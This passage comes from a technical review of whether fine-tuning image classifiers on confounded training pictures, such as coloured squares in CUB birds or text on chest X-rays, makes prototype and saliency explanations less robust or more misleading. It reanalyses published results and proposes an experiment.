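After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, randomly chosen prototypes did as well as k-means prototypes (98.6% and 98.5%), but with frozen features the random ones did worse (93.2% against 95.6%). Angelov and colleagues attribute this to fine-tuning, which moves pictures of the same class closer together. If almost any training picture of a ship would have produced the label "ship", the user learns little from the ship shown about why the network chose that label. Fine-tuning might therefore make prototype explanations less informative even on clean data. Nobody measured this effect,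 and it would be unrelated to confounders.

### Scores on confounded CUB

Angelov and colleagues ran their main test on the five bird species in Bontempelli and colleagues' confounded version of CUB. Every training picture of three of these species has a coloured square, and no test picture does. The researchers fine-tuned three backbones, VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT), on the confounded pictures for 15 epochs (passes through the training set) each. The method used 15 prototypes, which is 10% of the 150 original training pictures and presumably three per species.

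The table gives F1 scores in percent, with confidence intervals over five runs. "Network's own classifier" is the fine-tuned network without prototypes.

| Training pictures | Features | Classifier | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | Fine-tuned | Network's own classifier | 73.99 ± 2.91 | 70.42 ± 2.68 | 69.06 ± 4.40 |
| Confounded | Frozen | Averages | 78.52 ± 1.31 | 76.68 ± 1.63 | 80.70 ± 2.26 |
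| Confounded | Fine-tuned | Averages | 73.19 ± 1.43 | 67.16 ± 2.25 | 66.58 ± 5.81 |
| Confounded | Frozen | Real images | 64.13 ± 1.37 | 67.68 ± 0.90 | 82.88 ± 2.17 |
| Confounded | Fine-tuned | Real images | 71.00 ± 2.92 | 69.03 ± 1.19 | 73.99 ± 5.19 |
| Original | Fine-tuned | Network's own classifier | 83.66 ± 1.16 | 83.49 ± 1.22 | 93.92 ± 1.31 |
| Original | Frozen | Averages | 80.01 ± 1.27 | 80.10 ± 1.66 | 90.67 ± 1.13 |
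| Original | Fine-tuned | Averages | 81.98 ± 1.53 | 79.38 ± 2.87 | 92.85 ± 1.70 |
| Original | Frozen | Real images | 72.11 ± 1.62 | 72.64 ± 1.87 | 88.57 ± 0.96 |
| Original | Fine-tuned | Real images | 78.90 ± 2.77 | 80.05 ± 2.64 | 92.80 ± 1.77 |

Angelov and colleagues emphasise the result for the ViT with average prototypes. Its frozen features score 14 points higher than its fine-tuned ones on confounded data, but 2 points lower on the original photographs. The squares also remove the ViT's advantage over the two older networks. Its own classifier scores about 10 points higher than theirs after fine-tuning on clean pictures, but no higher after fine-tuning on confounded ones.

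The pattern does not hold consistently for real-image prototypes, the variant whose prototypes a person can inspect directly. For VGG-16, fine-tuned features score 7 points higher than frozen ones even on confounded data, and the preprint bolds the fine-tuned score as the better one. For ResNet-50, the two are about equal. Frozen features score clearly higher only for the ViT, by 9 points. The journal version's table therefore contradicts its statement that fine-tuning gives "consistently inferior performance" under confounding.

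However, the raw scores reflect both how well the features distinguish the birds and how much confounding hurts them. With real-image prototypes, frozen VGG-16 and ResNet-50 features distinguish these birds poorly, scoring about 7 points below the fine-tuned features even before the squares are added. The loss due to confounding is a better measure of vulnerability, so the next table subtracts each score on confounded data from the matching score on original data. The last column shows the additional loss with fine-tuning, with an interval calculated on the assumption that the four scores used vary independently.

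| Backbone | Prototypes | Loss, frozen | Loss, fine-tuned | Additional loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Averages | 1.5 | 8.8 | 7.3 ± 2.8 |
| VGG-16 | Real images | 8.0 | 7.9 | −0.1 ± 4.6 |
| ResNet-50 | Averages | 3.4 | 12.2 | 8.8 ± 4.3 |
| ResNet-50 | Real images | 5.0 | 11.0 | 6.1 ± 3.6 |
| ViT | Averages | 10.0 | 26.3 | 16.3 ± 6.6 |
| ViT | Real images | 5.7 | 18.8 | 13.1 ± 6.0 |

By this measure, the evidence that fine-tuning increases the damage from a confounder is stronger than the raw scores suggest, and on this dataset it is fairly clear. The fine-tuned features lose more than the frozen ones in five of the six comparisons and the same amount in the sixth. The raw scores still matter to a developer choosing a model for clean pictures, and they favour fine-tuning for VGG-16 with real-image prototypes.

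The fine-tuned networks still learned a good deal about the birds, scoring between 67% and 74% F1 on the test pictures. Sooty albatrosses and anis had no squares in training. A network that recognised the other three species only by their squares might, on the test pictures, mistake both marked albatrosses for sooty albatrosses and the auklets for anis. Its F1 score would then be about 25%, even if it recognised the two unmarked species perfectly.

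### How far the scores can be trusted

The intervals probably understate the uncertainty, because they reflect only the variation between five runs that all share the same 132 test pictures. With a test set this small, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 3.5 points. Part of this error cancels when two models are compared on the same pictures, but a different set of five species could still give noticeably different results.

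The fine-tuned ViT's results also varied much more between runs than the frozen one's. The squares evidently affected some of its runs less than others, so the outcome may depend on details of training. Angelov and colleagues report only one length of fine-tuning for the birds, and they did not vary the learning rate or stop training early. Gentler fine-tuning might have kept more of the pretrained features.

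It is also unclear why the ViT differs from the other networks. Angelov and colleagues present its results as a property of modern architectures, but it was also pretrained differently, on 3.6 billion Instagram pictures and on ImageNet. Its frozen features already separated the five species well, scoring 89–91% on the original data. Perhaps an older architecture with equally broad pretraining would have done just as well. With less pretraining, a ViT might have had weaker frozen features, and fine-tuning might then have done little harm.

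The table does not isolate the effect of fine-tuning on confounded labels, because its two halves differ both in the pictures used for fine-tuning and in the pictures that supply the prototypes. A control network fine-tuned on clean pictures, with prototypes from marked pictures, would show how much of the loss arises only because the prototypes contain squares. Without this control, it is unclear whether the problem is fine-tuning on the squares or whether fine-tuned features in general react more strongly to unexpected marks.

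There is also no linear probe on the frozen features. A probe would show whether the features are robust or whether the nearest-prototype rule protects them by not using the labels. This matters because most developers who freeze a backbone train a linear layer on top of it.

### Why an albatross moves towards the wrong species

A simplified calculation can explain how fine-tuning might produce these errors. Suppose that a square adds a vector $s$ to the features of every black-footed albatross in the training set, and that black-footed and sooty albatrosses otherwise differ by a vector $b$. An unmarked test picture of a black-footed albatross also has individual peculiarities, such as its pose, which contribute a vector $w$. If these three vectors are at right angles to one another, the squared distances from the test picture to the two average prototypes are

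$$d^2_{\text{black-footed}} = |w|^2 + |s|^2, \qquad d^2_{\text{sooty}} = |w|^2 + |b|^2$$

The network therefore chooses the wrong species whenever the square changes the features more than the difference between the species does. For example, let $|w| = 5$ and $|b| = 2$. If $|s| = 1$, the squared distances are 26 and 29, and the network chooses correctly. If fine-tuning raises $|s|$ to 3, the distances become 34 and 29, and the network predicts "sooty albatross". Training on the confounded pictures favors this change, because increasing either $|s|$ or $|b|$ separates the two species in the training set and the square is the easier cue.

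The calculation also predicts which error is most likely. The Laysan albatross prototypes contain their own squares, which make them less similar to an unmarked picture. The sooty albatross has no squares, so it is the most likely wrong answer.

Angelov and colleagues found a pattern of this kind in the features of their ViT. They compared the training pictures of each species with the test pictures of each species using the Wasserstein-2 distance, which measures how far one cloud of points must move to coincide with another. For two clouds of $n$ points $u_i$ and $v_i$, it is

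$$W_2 = \sqrt{\min_{\pi} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert u_i - v_{\pi(i)} \rVert^2}$$

where $\pi$ runs over all the ways of pairing the points. In the fine-tuned ViT, the test pictures of the black-footed albatross were closer to the training pictures of the sooty albatross than to those of their own species. In the frozen ViT, the training and test pictures of each species matched more closely.

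A two-dimensional plot of the features shows a similar pattern. It was made with t-SNE, which is designed to keep neighbouring points together but distorts larger distances. The Wasserstein distances are better evidence because they use all the features. Both help explain the loss in F1, but neither shows what a user would conclude from the prototypes.

### One albatross and its prototypes

The direct evidence about explanations is one test picture of a black-footed albatross, which the frozen ViT classifies correctly and the fine-tuned ViT mistakes for a sooty albatross. Angelov and colleagues show the three nearest and three farthest real-image prototypes for each network.

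| | Frozen ViT | Fine-tuned ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest | Black-footed albatross, 39.120 | Sooty albatross, 39.182 |
| Second nearest | Sooty albatross, 39.138 | Sooty albatross, 39.346 |
| Third nearest | Black-footed albatross, 39.164 | Sooty albatross, 39.436 |
| Third farthest | Groove-billed ani, 39.837 | Groove-billed ani, 39.802 |
| Second farthest | Groove-billed ani, 39.888 | Crested auklet, 39.834 |
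| Farthest | Groove-billed ani, 39.925 | Groove-billed ani, 39.890 |

The frozen network is right by a tiny margin. Its nearest prototype is only 0.018 closer than one of a sooty albatross, or about 0.05% of the distance. Even the farthest prototype, which shows a quite different bird, is only 2% farther away than the nearest. In the CIFAR-10 example, by contrast, the nearest prototype of a ship is at a distance of 28.1 and the farthest prototype, a horse, is at 53.0. The albatross example is therefore weak evidence that the frozen network robustly recognised the species, and a reader who saw the pictures without the distances would get too favourable an impression.

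The distances may even be typical of those between unrelated pictures. The preprint says that the features are normalised but not how. If each of the 768 features had a variance of 1, two randomly chosen pictures would lie about $\sqrt{2 \times 768} \approx 39.2$ apart. The nearest prototype would then be hardly closer to the albatross than an average picture.

This also undermines a warning sign that Angelov and colleagues propose. They observe that misclassified pictures tend to lie farther from their nearest prototypes, and they consider distances between frozen features comparable across datasets. In their examples from other datasets, correctly classified pictures lie at distances of 22 to 28 from their nearest prototypes, and misclassified pictures at 34 to 37. By that standard, the correctly classified albatross, at 39.1, would look misclassified.

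### Whether the fine-tuned prototypes mislead

Angelov and colleagues set two requirements for an interpretable model. It should resist confounders, and if a confounder does affect it, the explanation should highlight the confounder. The F1 scores test the first requirement. Testing the second would require measuring how often the squares influence a decision and how often the explanation reveals this, which they did not measure.

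The fine-tuned network's explanation of the albatross is faithful in a narrow sense. The network classified the bird as a sooty albatross because the nearest prototype was a picture of that species, and the display shows that picture. But a user who sees three sooty albatrosses will probably conclude that the network confused two similar birds. Neither the test picture nor the sooty albatross prototypes contain a square, so nothing in the display suggests that the missing square made the difference. If the missing square did cause the error, this is a miss of the same kind as the sheep that Bacha and George's network failed to recognise without its red square.

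The frozen network's explanation has the opposite problem. Every training picture of a black-footed albatross contains a square, so the network's two prototypes for that species must contain squares. An attentive user might conclude that the network relies on the squares. That would be at least partly wrong, because the network recognised the bird in the test picture, which had no square.

Every training picture of a marked species has a square, so any real-image prototype of that species contains one, whether the backbone is frozen or fine-tuned. A user therefore cannot tell from the prototypes which network depends more on the squares. A user who took the squares as a warning would be more correct about the fine-tuned network, which the squares harmed more. With average prototypes, the user can inspect only the pictures in each cluster, which contain the same squares.

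What a user learns also depends on the test picture. Suppose someone pasted a black-footed albatross's square onto a sooty albatross and the fine-tuned network changed its answer to "black-footed albatross". The nearest prototypes would then show a different species with the same square, which would expose the shortcut quite clearly. On a marked picture of a black-footed albatross, both the bird and the square would match, and the user could not tell which mattered. The study tested neither kind of picture, so its single example does not show how often fine-tuned prototypes hide or reveal the shortcut.

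### The source cited for the claim

In their introduction, Angelov and colleagues present the link between fine-tuning and misleading explanations as already established. They write that in architectures such as ProtoPNet, "finetuning leads to confounding interpretations", citing Bontempelli and colleagues, but the cited paper does not support this statement.

Bontempelli and colleagues froze the backbone to drive training towards changing the prototypes, and did not train a version with a fine-tuned backbone. Their control, a ProtoPNet trained without squares, does not test the effect of fine-tuning. If anything, their results count against freezing as a remedy, since the squares became prototypes even with a frozen backbone.

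The statement is more defensible if "finetuning" means any training on the target dataset. Bontempelli and colleagues did fine-tune the network in that sense, because they trained its prototypes on the confounded labels. But then the important difference is whether the prototypes come from training on labels or from clustering, which is a separate question from whether the backbone is frozen. IDEAL's comparison changes only the backbone and keeps the clustering the same, so it cannot explain what happened in ProtoPNet.

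The two studies are compatible on this reading. Clustering within each species does not reward using the squares, so the squares do less damage, although the frozen ViT still lost 6 to 10 points.

### An experiment that would test the claim

A proper test would have to measure the network's reliance on the confounder separately from the accuracy of its explanation. Confounded CUB suits this well because the unmarked photographs still exist, so researchers can compare each marked picture with the original without filling in the area behind the square.

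The researchers would make three versions of one pretrained backbone: one frozen, one fine-tuned on the original pictures and one fine-tuned on the marked pictures. All three would take their prototypes from the same marked pictures. The researchers could repeat this with clustered prototypes, a ProtoPNet and a linear probe to cover more than one way of using the features. They would also need several fine-tuning procedures and many more than five species.

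To measure reliance on the squares, they would make three copies of every test picture: one without a square, one with its own species' square and one with another species' square. The share of predictions that change between copies measures how much the network depends on the squares, without using prototype or saliency explanations. This is the test Adebayo and colleagues used for their planted signals, applied in both directions.

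For whole-image prototypes, the researchers could then calculate how much a square contributed to a match. Let $p$ be a marked prototype picture and $p'$ the original photograph without the square. For a test picture $x$, the contribution is

$$\Delta = \lVert \phi(x) - \phi(p') \rVert^2 - \lVert \phi(x) - \phi(p) \rVert^2$$

A positive $\Delta$ means the square brought the prototype closer to the test picture, and a negative $\Delta$ means it pushed the prototype away, as it may have done with the black-footed albatrosses in the fine-tuned ViT. If replacing all the marked prototypes with their originals made the network recognise the bird, then the squares in the prototypes caused the error, even though the display contained only unmarked sooty albatrosses.

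Part-prototypes have activation maps, which allow another measurement. Bontempelli and colleagues calculated how much of each prototype's activation fell on the bird with a formula called activation precision:

$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\sum_{j \in T_i} m_{ij}\, a_{ij}}{\sum_{j \in T_i} a_{ij}}$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is the activation at pixel $j$ of picture $i$, $T_i$ contains the 5% of pixels with the highest activation, and $m_{ij}$ is 1 on the bird and 0 elsewhere. If $m_{ij}$ marked the square instead, the measure would show how strongly the explanation highlights the confounder. The researchers could compare this with the fall in the prototype's activation when they remove the square. A large fall with little activation on the square would be a miss, and a small fall with high activation on the square would be a false alarm.

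Networks that rely heavily on the squares will produce more explanations with squares in them, which could be mistaken for a fault in the explanations. The researchers should therefore compare frozen and fine-tuned networks that rely on the squares equally. They could do this by adjusting the share of training pictures that carry a square until the same proportion of predictions changes in both networks.

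Finally, each participant could see the prototypes for several pictures and predict whether adding or removing the square would change the label. The researchers know the right answers from the edited copies, so they could count how often people draw a false conclusion about each kind of network. They should repeat the test with natural backgrounds. If people made more mistakes about fine-tuned networks than about frozen ones that relied equally on the confound, fine-tuning would have made the explanations more misleading. If the difference disappeared in that comparison, it would have come from what the networks had learned.

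## Other evidence on what fine-tuning does

Fine-tuning on confounded pictures might damage a network's features, make its predictions depend more on the confounder, or make its explanations more misleading. IDEAL measured only the predictions. Studies of other networks and datasets provide fairly good evidence about features and predictions, and this evidence supports part of the claim. The evidence about explanations is weaker, and most of it comes from networks without a planted confounder.

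### The feature-distortion argument

Kumar and colleagues gave a theoretical reason to expect damage in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022). They analysed a simple network in which a matrix $B$ turns a picture $x$ into features and a last layer $v$ turns the features into a score, $f(x) = v^{\top}Bx$. If the score on a training picture is off by $e$, one step of fine-tuning with step size $\eta$ changes the features of any other picture $x'$ by

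$$\Delta B\,x' = -\eta\, e\, v\,(x^{\top}x')$$

The features therefore change most for pictures that resemble the training pictures. A picture with nothing in common with them ($x^{\top}x' = 0$) keeps its old features, but the last layer has adapted to the new ones and no longer fits the old. The errors are largest at the start, because a new last layer usually begins with random weights, so the features shift before it has learned anything useful. Kumar and colleagues recommended training the last layer first and then the whole network. Across ten datasets, ordinary full fine-tuning was on average about 2 points more accurate than a linear probe on test pictures like the training ones, and about 7 points less accurate on those of a different kind.

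This argument is about unfamiliar pictures, such as sketches shown to a network trained on photographs. A sparrow over water is familiar, since the training set contains plenty of both sparrows and water. Distortion may explain why IDEAL's features lost distinctions between CIFAR-100 classes after fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, but it does not explain why a network would come to rely more on a coloured square than on plumage.

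Kirichenko and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion in the same year, in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They took networks trained on confounded data, kept the backbone, and fitted a new last layer on a small set of pictures in which every combination of label and confounder was equally common. This restored much of the accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds. The backbone must therefore have kept information about the bird, because a new last layer can't recover information that the backbone has lost.

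### What survives in a confounded backbone

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, measured how much of the damage lies in the features and how much in the last layer. They fine-tuned four networks pretrained on ImageNet: VGG-11, ResNet-18, ConvNeXt-T and DeiT-Ti, a small vision transformer. The confounder was a handwritten digit blended into the corner of the picture in CIFAR-10, the background in Waterbirds, and the person's sex in CelebA, a collection of face photographs that the networks sorted by hair colour. In the clean version of each dataset, the confounder was present but unrelated to the label. In the strongest confounded version, it matched the label in at least 127 of every 128 training pictures.

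They then built mixed networks. For example, they trained a whole network on clean pictures and, at every step, also trained an extra last layer on the confounded versions of the same pictures. This extra layer learned from confounded labels but used clean features. The table shows error rates on clean test pictures for three of the twelve combinations of network and dataset. The two middle columns are calculated from the published shares of the added error.

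| Dataset and network | All clean | Only the last layer confounded | Only the features confounded | All confounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | 7.2% | 7.2% | 18.2% | 52.4% |
| Waterbirds, ResNet-18 | 2.1% | 2.2% | 7.4% | 18.2% |
| CelebA, ConvNeXt-T | 5.8% | 8.4% | 7.6% | 20.8% |

On CIFAR-10 and Waterbirds, a last layer trained on confounded labels but with clean features produced less than 1% of the error that the fully confounded network added, for all four networks. On CelebA, the share was up to 17.5%. This supports part of the claim about fine-tuning, because the large errors appeared only when the backbone had also learned from the confounded pictures.

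The results for confounded features support Kirichenko and colleagues. Across all the networks and datasets, a last layer trained on clean pictures removed 67–88% of the added error, so most of the information about the object was still there. But with the new last layer, VGG-11 was still wrong on 18% of the CIFAR-10 pictures, compared with 7% for the clean network.

Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that shallow layers mostly encode the confounder and deep layers mostly forget core features. The claim about shallow layers holds better for some confounders than for others. They divided each network into six blocks, and in DeiT-Ti the second and third blocks accounted for about 80% of the encoding of the digit. A person's sex is a more complicated cue, and in every network the fifth block, just before the last layer, accounted for about 60% of its encoding.

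The word "forget" in the second half can mislead, because the features can still encode the bill even when the last layer doesn't use it. Their sixth block is the last layer, which accounts for the 67–88% of the error that retraining removes. The remaining 12–33% is the actual loss in the features, and most of it occurs in the fifth block.

The study does not compare confounded fine-tuning with leaving a pretrained backbone unchanged. Its clean networks had trained on pictures in which the digit appeared at random, which pushes a network to disregard the digit. An ImageNet backbone has had no such training. The results show that suitable features can protect a last layer from confounded labels, but ordinary pretrained features may not do so.

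### How a linear probe picks up the confounder

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, explain why a probe can rely on a confounder even if the features never change. They consider a probe trained by logistic regression on features that separate the classes perfectly. With a very weak penalty on large weights, the probe approaches the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest weights that still give every training picture a score of at least 1 in the right direction. The quantity it minimises is

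$$\lVert w \rVert^2 = \sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}$$

where $k$ runs over uncorrelated directions in the features, $\lambda_k$ is the variance of the features along direction $k$, and $v_k$ is the classifier's reliance on that direction after scaling it to a variance of 1. Relying on a direction with a large variance costs little, so the probe prefers features that vary a lot.

Suppose the presence of a square matches the label in every training picture, as it does for a marked species in confounded CUB. Let the bill feature be $\pm 1$ and the square feature be $\pm s$, always with the same sign. The smallest weights that give a score of 1 are $1/(1+s^2)$ for the bill and $s/(1+s^2)$ for the square. The square's share of the score is therefore $s^2/(1+s^2)$, which is half when $s = 1$, 96% when $s = 5$ and 4% when $s = 0.2$.

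Frozen features therefore protect a probe from the confounder if they respond to it weakly, and fine-tuning can remove that protection by strengthening the response. IDEAL does not include a linear probe. If this account is right, the probe's result would have depended on how strongly the pretrained vision transformer responds to coloured squares compared with differences in plumage.

As a remedy, Holstege and colleagues propose whitening, which rescales the features so that all uncorrelated directions have the same variance before the probe is fitted. Whitening raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 percentage points. It also helped on CelebA but made no significant difference in a text task. The method needs no labels for the confounder. It adds no information to the features, so the ordinary probe must have failed to use useful information already in them. But whitening would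 not help in the example of the square, because the square and the bill never vary separately. It could also do harm if the core feature has a larger variance than the confounder.

In the main image experiments, these probes were trained on fixed features from a ResNet-50 that the researchers had first fine-tuned on the benchmark's own confounded pictures and then frozen. The experiments therefore give further evidence that useful information survives confounded fine-tuning. The mathematics applies equally to a backbone frozen from the start, and Bontempelli and colleagues' prototypes, which learned the squares over a frozen VGG-16, are a related practical example.

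### Attention to text on chest X-rays

Evidence about explanations is harder to find. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (Muhumuza and Kalenzi, 2026) compares attention heads before and after fine-tuning. Each layer of a vision transformer contains several of these heads. A head gives each patch of a picture a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and collects information from the patches in proportion to their weights. Researchers often display the weights as a kind of saliency map.

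The network was a ViT-Base/16 with 144 attention heads, pretrained on ImageNet. When the researchers gave it 200 chest X-rays from a COVID-19 collection, one head in the eighth of its 12 layers often attended to text in the top left corner. In the first X-ray they examined, the head put 35% of its attention on a single patch of text. For each X-ray, they divided the head's average attention to nine patches in that corner by its average attention to 36 patches in the centre, where the lungs are. They called the head's behaviour spurious if the ratio was above 2.

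| | Before fine-tuning | Last two layers fine-tuned | All layers fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays with a ratio above 2 | 61.5% | 61.0% | 62.5% |
| Average ratio | 35.6 | 34.8 | 29.2 |

Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that fine-tuning does not suppress the behaviour and may entrench it. The first conclusion fits the data well, since 121 of the 123 X-rays that were above the threshold stayed above it after full fine-tuning. The second conclusion does not fit well, because the rise from 61.5% to 62.5% is a net change of two X-rays, with four moving above the threshold and two moving below it. If movement in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur 69% of the time. The average ratio also fell by 18%, a statistically significant change in the opposite direction. The researchers dismiss this fall because a ratio of 29 is still extreme, but a net change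 of two X-rays deserves even less weight.

The middle column is a further reason for caution. Information in this network flows from earlier layers to later ones, so changing the last two layers cannot affect the attention of a head in the eighth. Yet one X-ray crossed the threshold and the average ratio shifted by 0.8. Something else must have differed between the measurements, perhaps how the images were processed, so a change of one or two X-rays can evidently arise without any change in the head.

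Even the head's persistence through fine-tuning provides little evidence about confounding. The researchers first measured the network before it had trained on X-rays, so the head cannot have learned by then that certain text goes with a certain diagnosis. It seems to respond to local contrast, which text in a dark corner provides. Muhumuza and Kalenzi argue that the head persisted because the text helps to predict the diagnosis, but they do not show that the text did so in the 200 X-rays they used for fine-tuning. With so few images and small training steps, fine-tuning may simply have changed the head very little. As a better experiment, they suggest fine-tuning one network on X-rays with text and another on the same number without it.

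They did show that the text draws the head's attention. When they painted over the corner with the surrounding texture, attention to the corner fell in 158 of the 200 X-rays. Attention to the lungs rose by about half on average in the X-rays above the threshold and hardly changed in the others.

But a head can attend to a patch without affecting the diagnosis, because later layers may not use what the head collects. To test this, the researchers switched off the head in a vision transformer that someone else had fine-tuned to diagnose chest X-rays. The diagnosis changed for 4.9% of the X-rays above the threshold and 5.2% of the others, so the head was no more important where it attended to text ($p = 0.340$). Switching off two other suspicious heads as well changed the diagnosis for 9.8% and 11.7% ($p = 0.532$). A second classifier also showed no difference.

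Muhumuza and Kalenzi take these results as evidence that other heads carry the same information, so that no test of the network's output can detect the shortcut. That is possible, but the results fit equally well with a classifier that doesn't use the text. They also come from different networks than the one in the table, and nobody measured how much that network relies on the text. A simple test would be to paint over the text and see whether the diagnosis changes. DeGrave and colleagues did something similar by swapping markers.

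### Frozen and unfrozen networks compared with human gaze

Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026) compared the saliency maps of a frozen and an unfrozen vision transformer in *Bridging Human and Model Attention*. In the frozen version, they trained only the last layer and the class token, a vector that gathers information for the final prediction. They computed the maps with a form of relevance propagation and compared them with records of where people looked in the same pictures. The pictures were birds from CUB, chest X-rays, and faces showing different emotions.

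They used three measures of similarity. After scaling each map so that its values add up to 1, the chi-square similarity between a saliency map $P$ and a gaze map $Q$ is

$$1 - \sum_u \frac{(P(u) - Q(u))^2}{P(u) + Q(u)}$$

where $u$ runs over the pixels. It ranges from $-1$ to 1. Jensen–Shannon similarity, which ranges from 0 to 1, also measures how far the two maps overlap. The third measure is the ordinary correlation between the pixel values. The table gives averages for the test pictures.

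| Pictures | Backbone | Accuracy | Jensen–Shannon | Chi-square | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Frozen | 83.7% | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.57 |
| Birds | Unfrozen | 87.6% | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| X-rays | Frozen | 73.8% | 0.65 | 0.56 | −0.04 |
| X-rays | Unfrozen | 81.3% | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Faces | Frozen | 70.2% | 0.44 | −0.02 | 0.28 |
| Faces | Unfrozen | 97.9% | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.46 |

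The paper's statements about these results seem to conflict. It says that letting the backbone adapt improves the explanations, but also that freezing it makes them more meaningful for medical images. One passage describes the frozen network as the fine-tuned one. The table shows that on birds and faces, the unfrozen network's maps were closer to human gaze by every measure. On X-rays, the frozen network's maps overlapped more with the gaze maps but had almost no correlation with them.

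A nearly even saliency map can have high overlap with people's gaze without correlating with it. Suppose a picture has four regions that receive 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of people's gaze. A map that gives them 24%, 26%, 26% and 24% has a chi-square similarity of 0.89, although its correlation with the gaze is zero. A map that gives 85% to the first region and 5% to each of the others gives the most weight to the region people looked at most. Its correlation is 0.77, but its chi-square similarity is only 0.55. The frozen network may therefore have scored well on X-rays because its maps were spread out, not because they matched what radiologists looked at. The unfrozen network's correlation of 0.16 is also weak.

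These results don't support the idea that fine-tuning generally makes saliency maps look worse to people. But they don't show whether the maps are faithful. If a network recognised birds by a watermark and its map highlighted the bill, the map would match human gaze very well but fail to reveal the watermark. The study didn't plant a confounder or test what the networks used. The difference in correlation on birds was also small, at 0.04, compared with a standard deviation of about 0.15 between pictures.

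### The last layer can change the map by itself

Comparisons of this kind depend on how the last layer was trained, even when the backbone is frozen. In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) trained last layers on identical frozen backbones with two losses (measures of error). Cross-entropy, the usual choice, uses class probabilities that must sum to 1, while binary cross-entropy treats each class as a separate yes-or-no decision.

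The researchers tested the explanations on grids of pictures from different classes, measuring how much of the positive credit for a class fell on the picture of that class. With layer-wise relevance propagation and a ResNet-50 backbone pretrained by the label-free method DINO, the share rose from 52% with cross-entropy to 92% with binary cross-entropy. With the image-and-text model CLIP as the backbone, it rose from 19% to 51%. Most other explanation methods also improved, but Grad-CAM did not improve consistently on conventional networks.

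The likely reason is that cross-entropy depends only on the differences between class scores. Adding the same amount to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so training does not determine that amount, but an explanation of a single class score includes it. Gairola and colleagues constructed two last layers that gave identical predictions for every picture, but one scored 65.7% in the grid test and the other 11.9%.

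This can produce both kinds of misleading explanation described earlier. Suppose a bird classifier's last layer uses only the bill, with a weight of $+2$ for "waterbird" and $-2$ for "landbird". Adding a weight of 5 for water to both classes changes no prediction, but a map for "waterbird" now highlights the water, which is a false alarm. Now suppose the classifier does use water, with a weight of $+1$ for "waterbird" and $-1$ for "landbird". Subtracting 1 from both gives weights of 0 and $-2$. The predictions stay the same, but the map for "waterbird" no longer highlights the water, which is a miss. A map of the difference between the two scores would avoid both errors, because anything added to both classes cancels out.

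Gairola and colleagues showed that explanations can change substantially while the features and even the predictions stay the same. If a researcher trains the last layers of a frozen and a fine-tuned network in different ways, a difference between their maps may therefore come from that training, not from fine-tuning the backbone. Gairola and colleagues did not study confounders, and a map that covers the right object in a grid may still be unfaithful.

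### What seems to decide the outcome

The strength of the correlation has the clearest effect on predictions. Tsoy and Konstantinov also tested a weaker version of each confounder, which matched the label in at least 15 of every 16 training pictures. Each cell in the table shows how many percentage points the confounder added to the error on clean test pictures, first for the weaker correlation and then for the stronger one.

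| Network | Digit (CIFAR-10) | Background (Waterbirds) | Sex (CelebA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 19.1 / 45.2 | 8.2 / 22.8 | 5.0 / 15.3 |
| ResNet-18 | 7.2 / 21.0 | 6.4 / 16.1 | 5.4 / 13.5 |
| DeiT-Ti | 5.2 / 14.1 | 7.4 / 17.9 | 5.5 / 14.6 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 3.2 / 9.7 | 2.9 / 10.1 | 5.6 / 15.0 |

The stronger correlation made the added error 2.4 to 3.5 times as large. In confounded CUB, every image of a marked species has a square, so IDEAL tested fine-tuning under conditions especially likely to make it look harmful. The confounder's visibility also matters. When the researchers blended the digit in more faintly, the stronger correlation added 22 points to VGG-11's error instead of 45.

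The choice of backbone mattered a lot for the digit and the background but hardly at all for sex. The transformer, DeiT-Ti, was not the most vulnerable network on any of the three datasets under the stronger correlation. This is evidence that architecture alone does not explain the large loss of IDEAL's vision transformer, although that network was much larger and had far broader pretraining. All the networks in the table were pretrained on ImageNet, so comparing them cannot show how much the breadth of pretraining matters.

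Much less is known about the effect of the amount of training, but one experiment with text gives a view of the process. Han and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Influence Tuning*, fine-tuned the language model BERT to tell short sentences from long ones. In training, 90% of the short sentences began with "Negative." and 90% of the long ones with "Positive.", but in the test set these words were unrelated to length. The lengths of the two groups overlapped, so even the best possible rule based on length could be right for only about 89% of the sentences. In training, the confounder was therefore about as good a predictor as the core feature.

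They tracked the model's reliance on the opening word with the kind of score that Bacha and George later used for pictures, which measures how similar the weight changes from training on two examples would be. For a given sentence, they took the average influence of training sentences with the same label and opening word, and subtracted the average influence of those with the same label but the other opening word. A difference of zero means the opening word has no effect on which examples influence the model.

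The difference was very high at the start of ordinary fine-tuning and ended at 0.093, compared with 0.019 for a model trained without the opening words. Test accuracy was 76% for the confounded model and 85% for the other. By this measure, the model relied on the confounder most early in fine-tuning and still relied on it at the end.

However, the high initial values may not show that the model relied on the word. Han and Tsvetkov prove that their score, when computed using only the last layer's weights for the correct class, equals the similarity between BERT's features for the two sentences. Two sentences that begin with the same word may have similar features before the model learns anything about the task. The final difference in accuracy is better evidence that the model used the word, but it does not show when the model began to do so.

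For images, the X-ray head that hardly changed after training on 200 pictures is consistent with the idea that a little fine-tuning changes a backbone very little. The training method may matter as much as the length of training. In Tsoy and Konstantinov's experiments, the choice of optimiser (the rule that turns errors into weight changes) explained about a third of the variation in which layers lost core features, more than the strength of the correlation did. None of these studies varied the length of fine-tuning on confounded images while measuring both the network's reliance on the confounder and the accuracy of its explanations.

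## Fine-tuning with feedback about wrong evidence

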